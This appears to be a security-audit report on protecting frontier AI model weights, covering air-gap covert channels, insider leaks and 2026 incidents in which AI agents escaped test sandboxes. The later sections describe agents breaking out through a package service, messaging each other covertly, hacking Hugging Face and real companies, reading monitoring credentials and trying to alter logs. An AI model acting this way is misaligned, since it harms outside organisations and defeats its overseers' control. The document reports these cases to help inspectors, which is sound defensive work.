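| Light from a screen | About 1 to 8 m | Under 100 bits per second | Malware inside and a camera with a view of the screen |
| Sound | About 15 m, or 30 m in one test with phones | 10 to 166 bits per second | Malware inside and a device nearby that can pick up the sound |
| Current in mains wiring | Along the wiring | 10 to 1,000 bits per second | Malware inside and a sensor on the power line |
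| Radio from memory, USB or graphics parts | About 5 to 10 m | 160 to 1,000 bits per second | Malware inside and a radio receiver nearby |
| Radio from a video cable (TrojPix, 2026) | Up to 208 m | Up to 8.1 million bits per second | Malware that can draw on the screen, and a radio receiver in range |

### How long a key or a model would take to leak

At 1,000 bits per second, the rate Guri reported in *RAMBO* (2024), a terabyte (8 trillion bits) would take about 254 years to leak, while a 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second. The key would take just over four minutes at one bit per second, and 32 hours through the fastest of the heat channels. Choi and colleagues likewise consider their channel suitable only for short secrets, such as keys and passwords.

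To get the model, a thief who has stolen the key also needs a copy of the encrypted weights, perhaps from a discarded disk or a less protected backup. Encryption is meant to make such a copy useless. An inspector should therefore ask where the encrypted copies are, as well as the keys. Changing the key protects copies the lab makes later, but a thief with an old copy can still open it with the old key.

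An AI agent could also send short messages through these channels. Five kilobytes of instructions would take 40 seconds at 1,000 bits per second. But someone would need to have a receiver nearby, so the agent would normally need an accomplice. An agent that finds a path to the internet can act on distant computers without one.

The TrojPix attack weakens the argument that weights are too large to leak this way. The Hacker News' *New TrojPix Attack Leaks Data From Air-Gapped Systems via Video Cable Emissions* (2026) reports that researchers at Shandong University in China reached a peak of 8.1 million bits per second, while most covert channels carry only bits or kilobits per second. At that peak speed, a terabyte would take 11 to 12 days to leak, about as long as it would take to send over a network connection capped at one megabyte per second. A 100-megabyte file, which could hold a great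 deal of source code, would take less than two minutes.

The researchers measured the peak speed and the 208-metre range separately, so their figures do not show that anyone could take a terabyte from 208 metres away in under two weeks. The malware also needs a video cable. Weights can be stored on servers with no monitor attached, and an inspector can check that by looking. If staff can open the weights from an ordinary workstation with a screen, the inspector should treat that workstation as part of the boundary.

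### Whether anyone has used these channels

Nobody has publicly confirmed an attack in which malware sent data across an air gap by sound, light, heat or radio emissions like those in the table. ESET found none among the 17 toolsets it reviewed. *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) describes the research as still at an early stage and aimed at showing what is possible. It also concludes that closed networks no longer protect data effectively, which is a stronger claim than laboratory demonstrations can support.

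The best-known report of real use remains unproven. In October 2013 Dragos Ruiu, a security researcher, described malware that he called badBIOS. He believed that infected machines without a network connection were communicating by ultrasound. One expert found each of the abilities he described plausible, while another wondered whether the story was a hoax. Ruiu then released data from the machines, and the people who examined it found nothing abnormal. Hanspach and Goetz's acoustic network, which attracted attention a few weeks later, showed that computers could communicate as Ruiu described, but not that his had done so.

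Critics also question the hardware used in the demonstrations. In *Mind the gap*, a profile of Guri, Columbia University researcher Eran Tromer noted that Guri's group often tests consumer computers, which leak more than the stripped-down machines at high-security sites. He still thought the group had made a "resounding case" against the idea of a perfect air gap. The demonstrations refute a claim that no signal can leave an air-gapped computer, but the published speeds and distances may not apply to a particular lab's servers.

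Others reply that states would not publish their successes, and the history of TEMPEST partly supports this. The US government had known of the problem for four decades before van Eck's paper, and van Eck wrote that advice on protection was not freely available. NSA recounts that in 1962 a US officer in Japan found an aerial hidden under the eaves of a government-run hospital, about 100 feet from his cipher centre. It was gone by the next day. In 1964 Americans found more than 40 microphones in their Moscow embassy, and a large metal grid buried in the ceiling above the communications area. NSA also noticed that Soviet interference limits set in 1954 were stricter for teleprinters than for industrial motors, although teleprinters were much quieter.

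These finds suggest that other governments were listening to machines, but they don't show what the listeners managed to read. Kuhn knew of few published cases in which an eavesdropper had gained a practical benefit. One was an operation against a cipher machine in the French embassy in London, which Peter Wright, a former officer of the British security service MI5, revealed in his memoirs. Other cases may well have stayed secret.

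Secrecy explains the lack of public cases better for eavesdropping than for covert channels. Someone eavesdropping with a receiver in a nearby building leaves no trace on the computer, whereas a covert channel needs malware, which security companies could have found in the tools they took apart. Attackers also have a simpler option in the USB drives that employees carry, which are far faster and need no receiver nearby. If a lab prevents attackers from using USB drives, covert channels become more attractive to the remaining attackers, so the record of attacks on ordinary air-gapped networks is a weaker guide to the risks for a very well-defended one.

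### What an inspector can check

A shielded room is a metal enclosure that weakens radio signals passing through its walls. A declassified US specification requires such rooms to cut a signal's power by a factor of ten billion across a wide range of frequencies. The inspector can have an accredited laboratory measure this reduction. Because the test measures the barrier rather than the computer, the inspector does not need to know what malware might do. A test of the computer's emissions during normal work can miss a signal that malware would produce later.

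Measurements of a shield apply only to its condition on the day they were taken. Van Eck pointed out that cables and ventilation need openings, and that each opening needs its own filter or grating. US staff who had to work in shielded rooms disliked them so much that they sometimes left the doors open. An inspector should check the door's seals and opening records as well as the laboratory's certificate, and ask for a new measurement after any building work.

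*ODINI* (2018) showed that slowly changing magnetic fields can carry data out of even an intact Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio waves. These fields carry data slowly and only over short distances, so the inspector can address most of this risk by checking who can get near the outside of the walls.

Shielding an entire AI cluster would be expensive and awkward because it needs large openings for power and cooling. It would be cheaper to shield only the devices that store keys, which are small and could go in a room of their own. The NSA once did this for the equipment that generated its keys, for $134,000. An inspector with time to examine only one room closely should choose the one with the keys.

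Distance makes radio leaks harder to pick up because the signals weaken as they spread. In open space the power falls to a quarter each time the distance doubles, so a receiver 100 metres away gets about one twenty-fifth of the power it would get at 20 metres. TEMPEST tests use distances of 1, 20 and 100 metres, according to Test & Measurement Tips, an engineering trade site. NATO's scheme has a grade of equipment for each distance, with the strictest for places where an attacker could be in the next room.

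To check a zone, an inspector needs a plan of everything inside the radius, including the floors above and below, the car park and any building across the street. If the lab rents space in a shared data centre, another company's servers may stand a few metres away, and a receiver among them would look like another piece of equipment. The lab may therefore not control the zone even if it owns every machine in its own area. TrojPix's reported range of 208 metres is more than twice the longest standard distance, so a 100-metre zone around ordinary office equipment is weaker evidence of isolation than it may appear.

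Bans on personal devices are easier to inspect. Phones and smartwatches contain microphones and other sensors, and several of the demonstrations used them as receivers. The inspector can see whether staff leave them in lockers, whether anyone checks, and whether people charge phones from the computers. Some sites also remove loudspeakers, but *PIXHELL Attack* (2024) and *DiskFiltration* showed that a computer without loudspeakers can still make usable sounds. Banning all microphones from the room therefore protects against more sound leaks than removing loudspeakers does, but neither measure stops a receiver outside from picking up radio signals.

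NSA described its certification of low-emission equipment as evidence that a company had shown that its product met the national standard and had the controls to keep later units compliant. The certificate therefore covers the product as sold, not a cable that a technician added last month or an uncertified machine in the next rack. An inspector should compare the certified configuration with what is installed.

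Customers often lack the knowledge or facilities to verify a product and have to rely on the seller, according to the Council of the European Union's *Information Assurance Security Guidelines on Accreditation of EU TEMPEST Companies* (2019). Under the guidelines, a national authority therefore accredits the companies themselves. It may begin by retesting their equipment in its own laboratory, then, as its confidence grows, move to shorter checks and finally to reading their documents. It can also inspect their premises and allow an established company to certify some of its own products.

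An AI auditor who receives such a certificate should find out whether the authority retested the equipment or only read the company's file. Governments keep many of the emission limits and test procedures secret, so an auditor without security clearance can confirm that a certificate is genuine and covers the installed equipment, but cannot judge whether the limit was strict enough for the attackers the lab wants to defend against.

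A test that only records what a device emits on its own can also miss leaks that an attacker induces. *Injected and Leaked* (Yan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary devices can be made to leak audio by directing radio waves at them from up to 30 metres away. NSA's public list of the ways machines leak is also incomplete, with the headings "Seismics" and "Flooding" in its released history sitting above passages the agency has largely blacked out. For an auditor without clearance, a clean result therefore rules out only the kinds of leak the laboratory tested for, at the sensitivity of its instruments, and not those that only governments may know about.

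## People who already have permission

Air gaps, shielding and blocked connections keep outsiders away from a machine, but they don't limit the staff who are allowed to use it. An employee who can already open the files doesn't need a smuggled drive or a nearby radio receiver to steal them. In the best-known insider leaks, people used access their employers had given them, and the employers usually learned of the loss from someone outside.

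### Manning and Teixeira

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave more than 700,000 military and diplomatic documents to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret material. Her job gave her an account on a classified network, where the army set few limits on what analysts could open. The Pentagon had banned USB drives after Agent.btz, but her workstation could still write discs, and she carried the documents out on them. The copying lasted about five months and ended because she described it online to Adrian Lamo, a former hacker, who went to the authorities.

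Jack Teixeira maintained computer systems at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts. He needed a top-secret clearance to work on the machines, but he didn't need to read the intelligence on them. Under a written rule, he could open only what his work required, but his account gave him access to far more. From early 2022 he shared secrets with a group on Discord, an online chat service. Supervisors warned him twice that autumn about his interest in intelligence reports, but he kept his access. The leak came to light in April 2023, after copies of what he shared spread to other sites and newspapers reported on them.

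Both held valid clearances, so an inspector who compared the list of cleared staff with the list of accounts would have found nothing wrong. Interviews would have been more likely to expose Teixeira, because colleagues had seen him taking notes.

### Snowden and the audit that followed

Edward Snowden was an NSA contractor in Hawaii who worked as a system administrator. Administrators maintain the machines, so they have privileged access, which is wider than an ordinary user's. By the government's count, he took about 1.5 million documents between August 2012 and May 2013. The public found out in June, when newspapers began to publish them. Motherboard reported that the NSA at that time had no reliable list of the people with privileged access, or of those allowed to move data on removable media such as USB drives.

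The NSA responded with 40 measures, called Secure-the-Net, and in June 2015 it told two congressional committees that it had completed 34 of them. Congress ordered an independent check. The Department of Defense Inspector General's report, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), is a rare public example of auditors testing whether promised controls on insiders existed. It was secret until the following year, when the government released a redacted version under freedom-of-information law (Government Executive, 2017).

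The auditors chose the seven measures on privileged access they thought most important and visited four sites: the NSA's headquarters, its Texas centre, its Utah data centre and a laboratory at North Carolina State University. They read policies and logs, interviewed managers and privileged users, and tried to get into server racks, the cabinets that hold the machines. They also tested whether the new login controls kept staff out of systems they weren't approved to use.

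| What the NSA had promised | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Tiers of access for administrators, according to their tasks | In place |
| A count of administrators, and no privileged access for users who did not need it | Done |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly in place, with unlocked racks at three of the four sites |
| A two-stage login for administrators | Partly in place, but missing for some high-risk users |
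| Software to monitor what privileged users do | Not fully in place |
| Fewer privileged users | No reduction shown, and the number later rose |
| Fewer people authorised to move data on removable media | No reduction shown, and the number later rose |

Two-person access means nobody can enter a room or carry out a sensitive task alone. The NSA applied this rule to rooms but had no guidance on who should hold the keys to the racks inside. Auditors who went into the rooms found unlocked racks. An inspector who had only read the policy, or watched two people badge in at the door, would have missed them.

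The two promised reductions failed because the NSA had no starting number. In July 2013, weeks after the leak, the agency declared that it had finished cutting the number of privileged users. The Department of Defense Inspector General repeatedly asked for the figures before and after the cut, but officials could not supply them. They had tracked privileged users in a manually kept spreadsheet that they no longer had. The agency had withdrawn privileged access from some users and made them reapply, which finally gave it a usable count. It should have used that count as the baseline for a reduction, but it reported the count as a reduction instead.

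Much the same happened with removable media. The agency's list of authorised people, also kept by hand, became corrupted in the months before the leak. In early 2014 the NSA required everyone who wanted authorisation to apply for it, compared the number of applications with an earlier estimate that it could not support, and considered the task complete. The number of authorised people then rose steadily over the next year. Any lab that announces a cut in standing access, as Anthropic did in August 2026, could have the same problem unless it keeps dated counts of the people with access.

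NSA officials defended their work as "a good news story" and said they had acted fast because the danger was urgent. They objected that no agency can eliminate the risk from insiders. The auditors accepted both points but replied that the agency could have planned better. They added that it had sometimes declared a measure complete before writing the internal reports on it. An auditor at an AI lab could look for this by comparing the date the lab announced a control with the date of the earliest evidence for it.

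The auditors did not choose the four sites at random, so their findings may not hold for the NSA as a whole. The government also blacked out most of the numbers, so outsiders cannot tell how many people had too much access. Later audits found similar problems. In 2018 the NSA's own inspector general reported that the agency had still not implemented its plans for multi-person access to data centres and equipment rooms, according to The Daily Beast. Euronews (2018) described a Pentagon audit of sites holding missile-defence information. Some server rooms had no locks, and at others staff kept the keys in unlocked filing cabinets. One data-centre manager said he hadn't known that he was supposed to secure them.

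### Nineteen months of uploads at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres that train its AI models. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024). The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. The trade secrets listed in the indictment did not include model weights.

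Google had many of the controls an auditor would ask about. It restricted the files to employees whose duties involved them, but Ding was one of them. It also monitored and logged certain transfers of data out of its network, but he copied the files in a way that helped him avoid immediate detection.

When Ding uploaded more files on 2 December 2023, Google noticed within six days. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but did not mention the earlier files. On about 29 December, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. Google's staff then searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads, the first of which was 19 months old.

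The evidence had been in Google's records all along. If an auditor had asked in 2023 whether Google logged file transfers, the company could truthfully have said yes. The auditor would have learned more by asking who reads the logs and how far back they look after an alarm.

Google's entry records were misleading too. A colleague scanned Ding's badge at the door on three days in December while Ding was in China, as Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* recounts, and investigators discovered this only when they watched the camera footage. A badge log shows only that someone scanned the badge, so a two-person rule that relies on badges also needs cameras or a guard. In TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*, Google responded to a question about how Ding had avoided detection by saying that it had strict safeguards and had quickly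 referred the case to law enforcement, but it did not explain how he had got past those safeguards.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The trial evidence covered more than 2,000 pages of confidential material, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended to benefit China's government or knew that he would, but let the theft counts stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He has appealed.

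### Models that leaked through partners

Labs also give access to people they do not employ. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, researchers at Palisade Research and the University of Oxford, describe two leaks of whole models. Meta meant to release its LLaMA model gradually to researchers and partners, but a copy appeared on the public message board 4chan a week after the announcement. The French company Mistral had reportedly shared a model with a few other companies, and an employee of one of them leaked it in January 2024.

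These leaks were discovered quickly because somebody published the weights. If the same people had sold a copy privately, Meta and Mistral might never have known. The lab's own logs and locked rooms don't protect a copy held by a partner, so an inspector needs a list of every organisation that has received the weights and permission to visit each one.

The access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 was different because the outsiders used the model but are not reported to have obtained its weights. Anthropic considered Mythos too dangerous for general release because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, and offered it to a dozen named partners and about 40 other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), citing documents and an unnamed source, reported that a small group in a private online forum gained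 access on the day of the announcement.

One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group found the model using that person's credentials and details from a data breach at another company. The group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report" of access through a contractor's systems and had no indication that its own systems were affected. That wording suggests that Anthropic learned of the group from the journalists, two weeks after the access began.

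Even if Anthropic's statement is entirely accurate, it may offer little reassurance. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) attributed the failure to the gap between Anthropic's controls and the contractor's, which an inspector who visited only Anthropic would not have seen. The number of people with access also made a leak likely. David Lindner, a security chief quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, estimated that thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access to the model, and said a leak "was bound to happen".

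### What an auditor could ask for

These cases suggest the evidence to request about insiders and the best way to test it.

| Evidence | How to test it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts with standing access to the weights | Watch staff export the list from the systems that hold the weights, then compare it with the lab's own list and with last year's | What the people on the list do with their access |
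| Records of approvals | Pick some at random and check the stated reason, the time the approver took and how often that approver refuses | A false reason that sounds plausible |
| A two-person rule | Arrive unannounced, try the doors and racks, and compare badge records with camera footage | Two people who cooperate, or a second person who doesn't understand what the first is doing |
| Removal of leavers' access | Compare departures, including those of contractors' staff, with the accounts still active | Anything copied before the person left |
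| Interviews | Talk to night staff, contractors and junior engineers without a manager present | People who lie, or who never noticed anything |

Ding resigned more than a year and a half after his first upload, so removing his access promptly when he left would have done little to stop him. Removing leavers' access promptly still matters because a forgotten account can stay active for years after the person leaves, and a thief who obtains the password can use it without drawing attention to any current employee.

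Interviews are most useful with the people around a suspect. Ding lied to Google's investigator, but the colleague who had scanned Ding's badge told Google that Ding had asked for the scan. Background checks could stop someone recruited in advance, as the engineer in the Stuxnet case reportedly was, but Manning, Snowden and Teixeira had all passed them.

None of this evidence is good at revealing misuse that looks like normal work. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 people can open a lab's weights and one of them is a thief. Over a year, monitoring software flags 90 per cent of thieves and 2 per cent of honest staff. It will flag about ten honest people and probably the thief, few enough for investigators to examine closely. But if the thief copies files only during tasks that require copying, the software may flag that person no more often than anyone else. The thief would then have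 a 98 per cent chance of going unflagged that year. The group using Mythos reportedly avoided hacking tasks to escape detection.

A lab can make this kind of theft harder by reducing the number of tasks that involve copying the weights. If nobody's job requires a full copy outside the cluster, any such copy is suspicious, whoever makes it. An auditor can then ask for a list of every full copy made in the past year, with the reason for each, and may be able to check all of them. Design documents like those Ding took are harder to protect, because engineers read and quote from them every day.

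### Secure rooms for frontier models

Governments keep their most sensitive intelligence in secure rooms, called SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities) in the United States. Volkov and colleagues propose using such rooms for outside audits of frontier models. Visitors hand in their phones and belongings, guards control the door, the walls block sound and radio signals, and staff regularly search for devices left behind. Inside, the auditor can work freely with the model's weights.

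The proposal responds to a conflict between security and good audits. After a leak, a lab may let outsiders use the model only through an online interface, which protects the weights but prevents most study of the model's internals. A secure room would allow that study without giving the auditor a copy to keep.

Manning and Teixeira both worked in secure rooms of this type, so the room alone is weak evidence of isolation. Manning carried her discs out past whatever checks there were, and Teixeira could memorise what he read and leave with it. Such a room protects weights better than documents, because nobody can memorise a terabyte or write it down. But the key that decrypts the weights would fit on a slip of paper, so the rule against carrying anything out has to cover paper too.

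The main objection is that secure rooms slow research. Volkov and colleagues do not know by how much, and mention possibilities from a 20 per cent loss of productivity to a tenfold loss. They expect the rooms to be affordable if labs and universities in the same city share them, but had not yet worked out the costs. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examine how governments enforce security rules in other industries. They warn more generally that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and keep out small firms.

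The objection is weaker for auditors, who might need the room for a few weeks, than for engineers who work on a model every day. For research staff, Volkov and colleagues suggest the milder measure of laptops that have no usable ports and connect only to the company's research systems. Staff could still read the screen and type but not plug in a drive, and the lab could lock a laptop remotely if its use looked suspicious. An inspector can check such a laptop in minutes by trying to connect a drive, but would still have to find out whether staff can reach the weights from any other machine.

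## AI test environments found open or breached in 2026

Unlike the leakers at the NSA and Google, AI agents that leave a sandbox go where they have no permission to be. In 2026, several companies discovered that their agents had reached the internet, usually after the agents had broken into someone else's computers. The isolation claims failed in two ways. Some sandboxes had an open connection from the start, while others worked as described until an agent found a flaw that nobody at the company knew about. An inspector could have found an open connection within minutes by trying it, but could have tested for weeks without finding an unknown flaw.

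### OpenAI's package service and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents left their "highly isolated" sandbox through Artifactory, the package service the sandbox was allowed to contact. OpenAI later published a technical report with the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Wrote a first file to the package service | No known response |
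| 12 May | Began leaving messages for one another there | No known response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the service | Around this time an internal team saw the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the service | A monitoring alert led responders to the test, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Found the intrusion on 5 July, rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
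| 8 July | Reached the internet again | No known response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No known response |
| 16–17 July | Continued working against OpenAI's own network | Read Hugging Face's disclosure and asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Took administrator control of a research cluster | Received the decisive alert, began stopping the tests and made the link to Hugging Face |

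Nearly eight weeks passed between the first unintended access and the alert that ended the tests, and during that time people at OpenAI saw part of the problem three times. A team watched agents use their message board in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or did not see why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI conceded that it should have responded earlier to some of them.

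If an inspector had asked in mid-June whether the sandbox was isolated, managers could honestly have said yes, but the team that watched the agents in May would have had to say no. The list of security incidents would not have shown the May access either, because nobody had opened an incident for it. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that investigated the models' behaviour, to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

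Responders found unauthorised accounts and other signs of an administrator-level intrusion, so they knew how far the agents had got into the service. They closed the routes they had identified and brought a rebuilt version online early on 6 July, but less than two days later agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. The rebuild also wiped the agents' messages from the live system, though OpenAI had already preserved the old storage, so that evidence was not lost.

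Once outside, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. At OpenAI they created network equipment that may have let internet traffic into a limited part of the company's systems, so a claim that outsiders could not get in would also have been doubtful. Staff had reported by 23 July that all work with the responsible family of models was over, but on 29 July they shut down another version that they had found after that report.

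Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had detected and analysed the break-in itself, largely with its own AI. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' stored files and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced.

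OpenAI had even better records, because it could read the agents' written reasoning, some of which openly discussed the break-in. It had automatic monitors for such reasoning but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitors it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But by then its researchers had studied this incident and adjusted their monitoring to recognise similar behaviour, so the monitors may be less effective against unfamiliar behaviour than the estimate suggests.

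Some agents also tried to erase or alter the record of their own work. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had changed the logs that its graders and monitors use. But Axios reported that OpenAI's agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's monitoring tool. The agents may not have used those credentials, but an inspector would want a copy of the logs from somewhere the agents could not reach.

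The internet boundary failed through unknown flaws, but the boundary between agents in the same environment had been open from the start. OpenAI meant most of its agents to work separately, but it had given them a shared login for the package service, so they could leave messages for one another without exploiting anything. An inspector could have found this by reading the list of accounts and asking what each could write to.

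A second model escaped from a similar sandbox. OpenAI disclosed on 20 July, the day before it announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in, that it had paused the pre-release model because of the escape. The Californian broadcaster KQED reported that this sandbox, too, could reach the internet only through one internal service that fetched packages.

### One misconfigured environment and three labs

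On 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's announcement two days earlier, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began rereading their transcripts to look for escapes. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The six runs made up three incidents, each at a different organisation.

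All three incidents involved a test environment run by Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for several labs. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that the machines were offline. In fact they were online, which neither company knew because they had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The earliest incidents date from April, so the connection went unnoticed for at least twelve weeks. Anthropic has not said when it first opened.

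The models did not need advanced methods to get in. Opus 4.7 took credentials and accessed several hundred rows of live data at a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, neither of which had noticed anything.

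The transcripts had contained the evidence since April, and staff found all three incidents within two days of starting to search them. An inspector who read only 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts, chosen at random, would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing one of the six runs that ended in a break-in, and would have needed to read about 15,400 for an even chance. The connection may also have been open in many other runs, and on any affected machine, trying once to load a public website would have exposed the fault.

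Irregular's other clients had the same problem. OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that Irregular had notified it six days earlier of a test in which OpenAI models attacked a real website. As with Anthropic, testers had told the models that they had no internet access, and the site had the same name as a fictional target. OpenAI learned of this incident from Irregular, even though it had by then spent more than a week investigating its own escape.

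Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. Its model, reportedly Muse Spark 1.1, had breached an unidentified company and altered that company's internal systems. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" by Irregular and promised a report after its investigation, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). Irregular replied that this was the "exact same" fault that Anthropic had disclosed and that no model had escaped from a sandbox, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

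US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive two days later, questioning the company's containment and its ability to detect unusual activity in real time. Irregular's reply addresses only part of these concerns. If the connection was open by mistake, no model had to defeat the containment, but somebody watching the traffic should still have noticed a test machine attacking a company on the internet.

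Three labs thus relied on an isolation claim that one mistake had made false. A regulator who asked each lab separately would have received the same wrong answer three times, and might have taken the agreement as confirmation. An inspector can instead ask each lab which outside firms run its tests, then inspect the shared suppliers directly.

### Cases at Google and Moonshot

Labs do not always announce what they find. In July Google learned of three cases in which its Gemini model had entered real companies' systems, but it disclosed them only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, Google's reasoning was that the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the target as real. Other companies may have applied the same standard and said nothing, so the public cases are a minimum count, and a lack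 of public reports is weak evidence that a lab's sandboxes have not been breached.

Frontier Security, an American firm that tested Kimi K3 independently of its Chinese developer, Moonshot, announced that the model had reached the public internet during a test. The firm had run the model in free sandbox software from the UK's AI Security Institute, the Insurance Journal (2026) reported. The model found the answers to its test on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but did not try to break into anyone's systems. Moonshot did not immediately comment, according to DealStreetAsia's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment*.

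Callahan, writing for the technology site Forkast, reports that Frontier blamed the model for lacking guardrails, while the UK institute blamed Frontier's configuration of the sandbox. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) also describes an unresolved dispute over the guardrails and the configuration. Both explanations could be true, since a model can use a connection that a tester left open. Anyone can download and run Kimi K3, so Moonshot cannot vouch for the sandbox. An isolation claim about such a model has to come from whoever is running it, and holds only for that installation.

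### OpenAI's second pause

OpenAI spent August strengthening its sandboxes, but on 20 September another of its research models reached the internet. The model found a gap in the network filtering of a restricted training environment, according to the company's incident report, cited in TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused training for the second time because its earlier upgrades had proved insufficient.

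Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, compared with weeks in the summer. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI's August rules expected staff to pause the most serious cases if they could not rule out a real breach within 30 minutes of being paged. The automatic stop that OpenAI described in November therefore needs to be tested on a live job.

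The September gap falls between the two kinds of failure. The filter let through traffic it should have blocked, so the path was open, and OpenAI could in principle have found it by testing its own rules. But it was harder to find than the ordinary connection on Irregular's machines, and a quick check that public websites would not load could easily have missed it.

Four days before this escape, OpenAI disclosed six other safety incidents and a new process for reporting such problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Such a process addresses the failure in May, when one team's observation did not reach the people who could act on it. An inspector could test the process by picking an odd event from the logs and asking who heard about it and when.

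OpenAI's models continued to look for ways out of their sandboxes. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions*, describes a model that lost its permitted connection because of a fault and then probed for another route to the internet. Similarly, the first attempt in May came after OpenAI accidentally gave an agent a task that depended on files it could not reach, and the agent tried to get out and fetch them.

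### A British test with the internet switched on

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

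In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to argue for it. The project's human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but noted that in several cases only someone's vigilance had prevented it.

The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test systems, and within an hour staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test itself, and it thinks such monitoring could have caught the behaviour sooner. On 3 August, it told OpenAI that one of the company's models was involved.

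An inspector checking AISI's isolation would have found no false statement, because AISI never claimed that the agents were offline. It used sandboxes to keep them away from its own internal systems, and it reports that none of them tried to break out. The sandboxes did not protect people outside AISI whom the agents could reach through the permitted internet connection. AISI had judged that risk acceptable for earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit the judgement quickly enough as models improved. An inspector assessing a test like this would have to ask why the agents needed the internet and what they were forbidden to do there.

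### What a connection test or the records would have shown

Meta's and Anthropic's models had internet access because of mistakes, while OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw. Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing* also makes this distinction. The evidence that would have exposed the problem depends on whether the cause was a mistake or an unknown flaw.

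| Case | If an inspector had tried to load a public website from inside | What the existing records held |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May to July | The controls would have refused | Internet access from 26 May |
| Irregular's machines | The website would have loaded | Break-ins from April |
| Kimi K3 | The website would have loaded, if AISI is right about the configuration | The model's visit to GitHub |
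| OpenAI, September | The controls would probably have refused | A warning within 15 minutes |
| AISI | The website would have loaded, as AISI intended | Unusual outgoing data on 28 July |

An incident at OpenAI supports the first row. On 9 July, the company's outbound controls blocked an agent that tried to reach the internet directly. An inspector who made the same attempt that day would have recorded a pass, even though agents had been getting out through the package service since 8 July.

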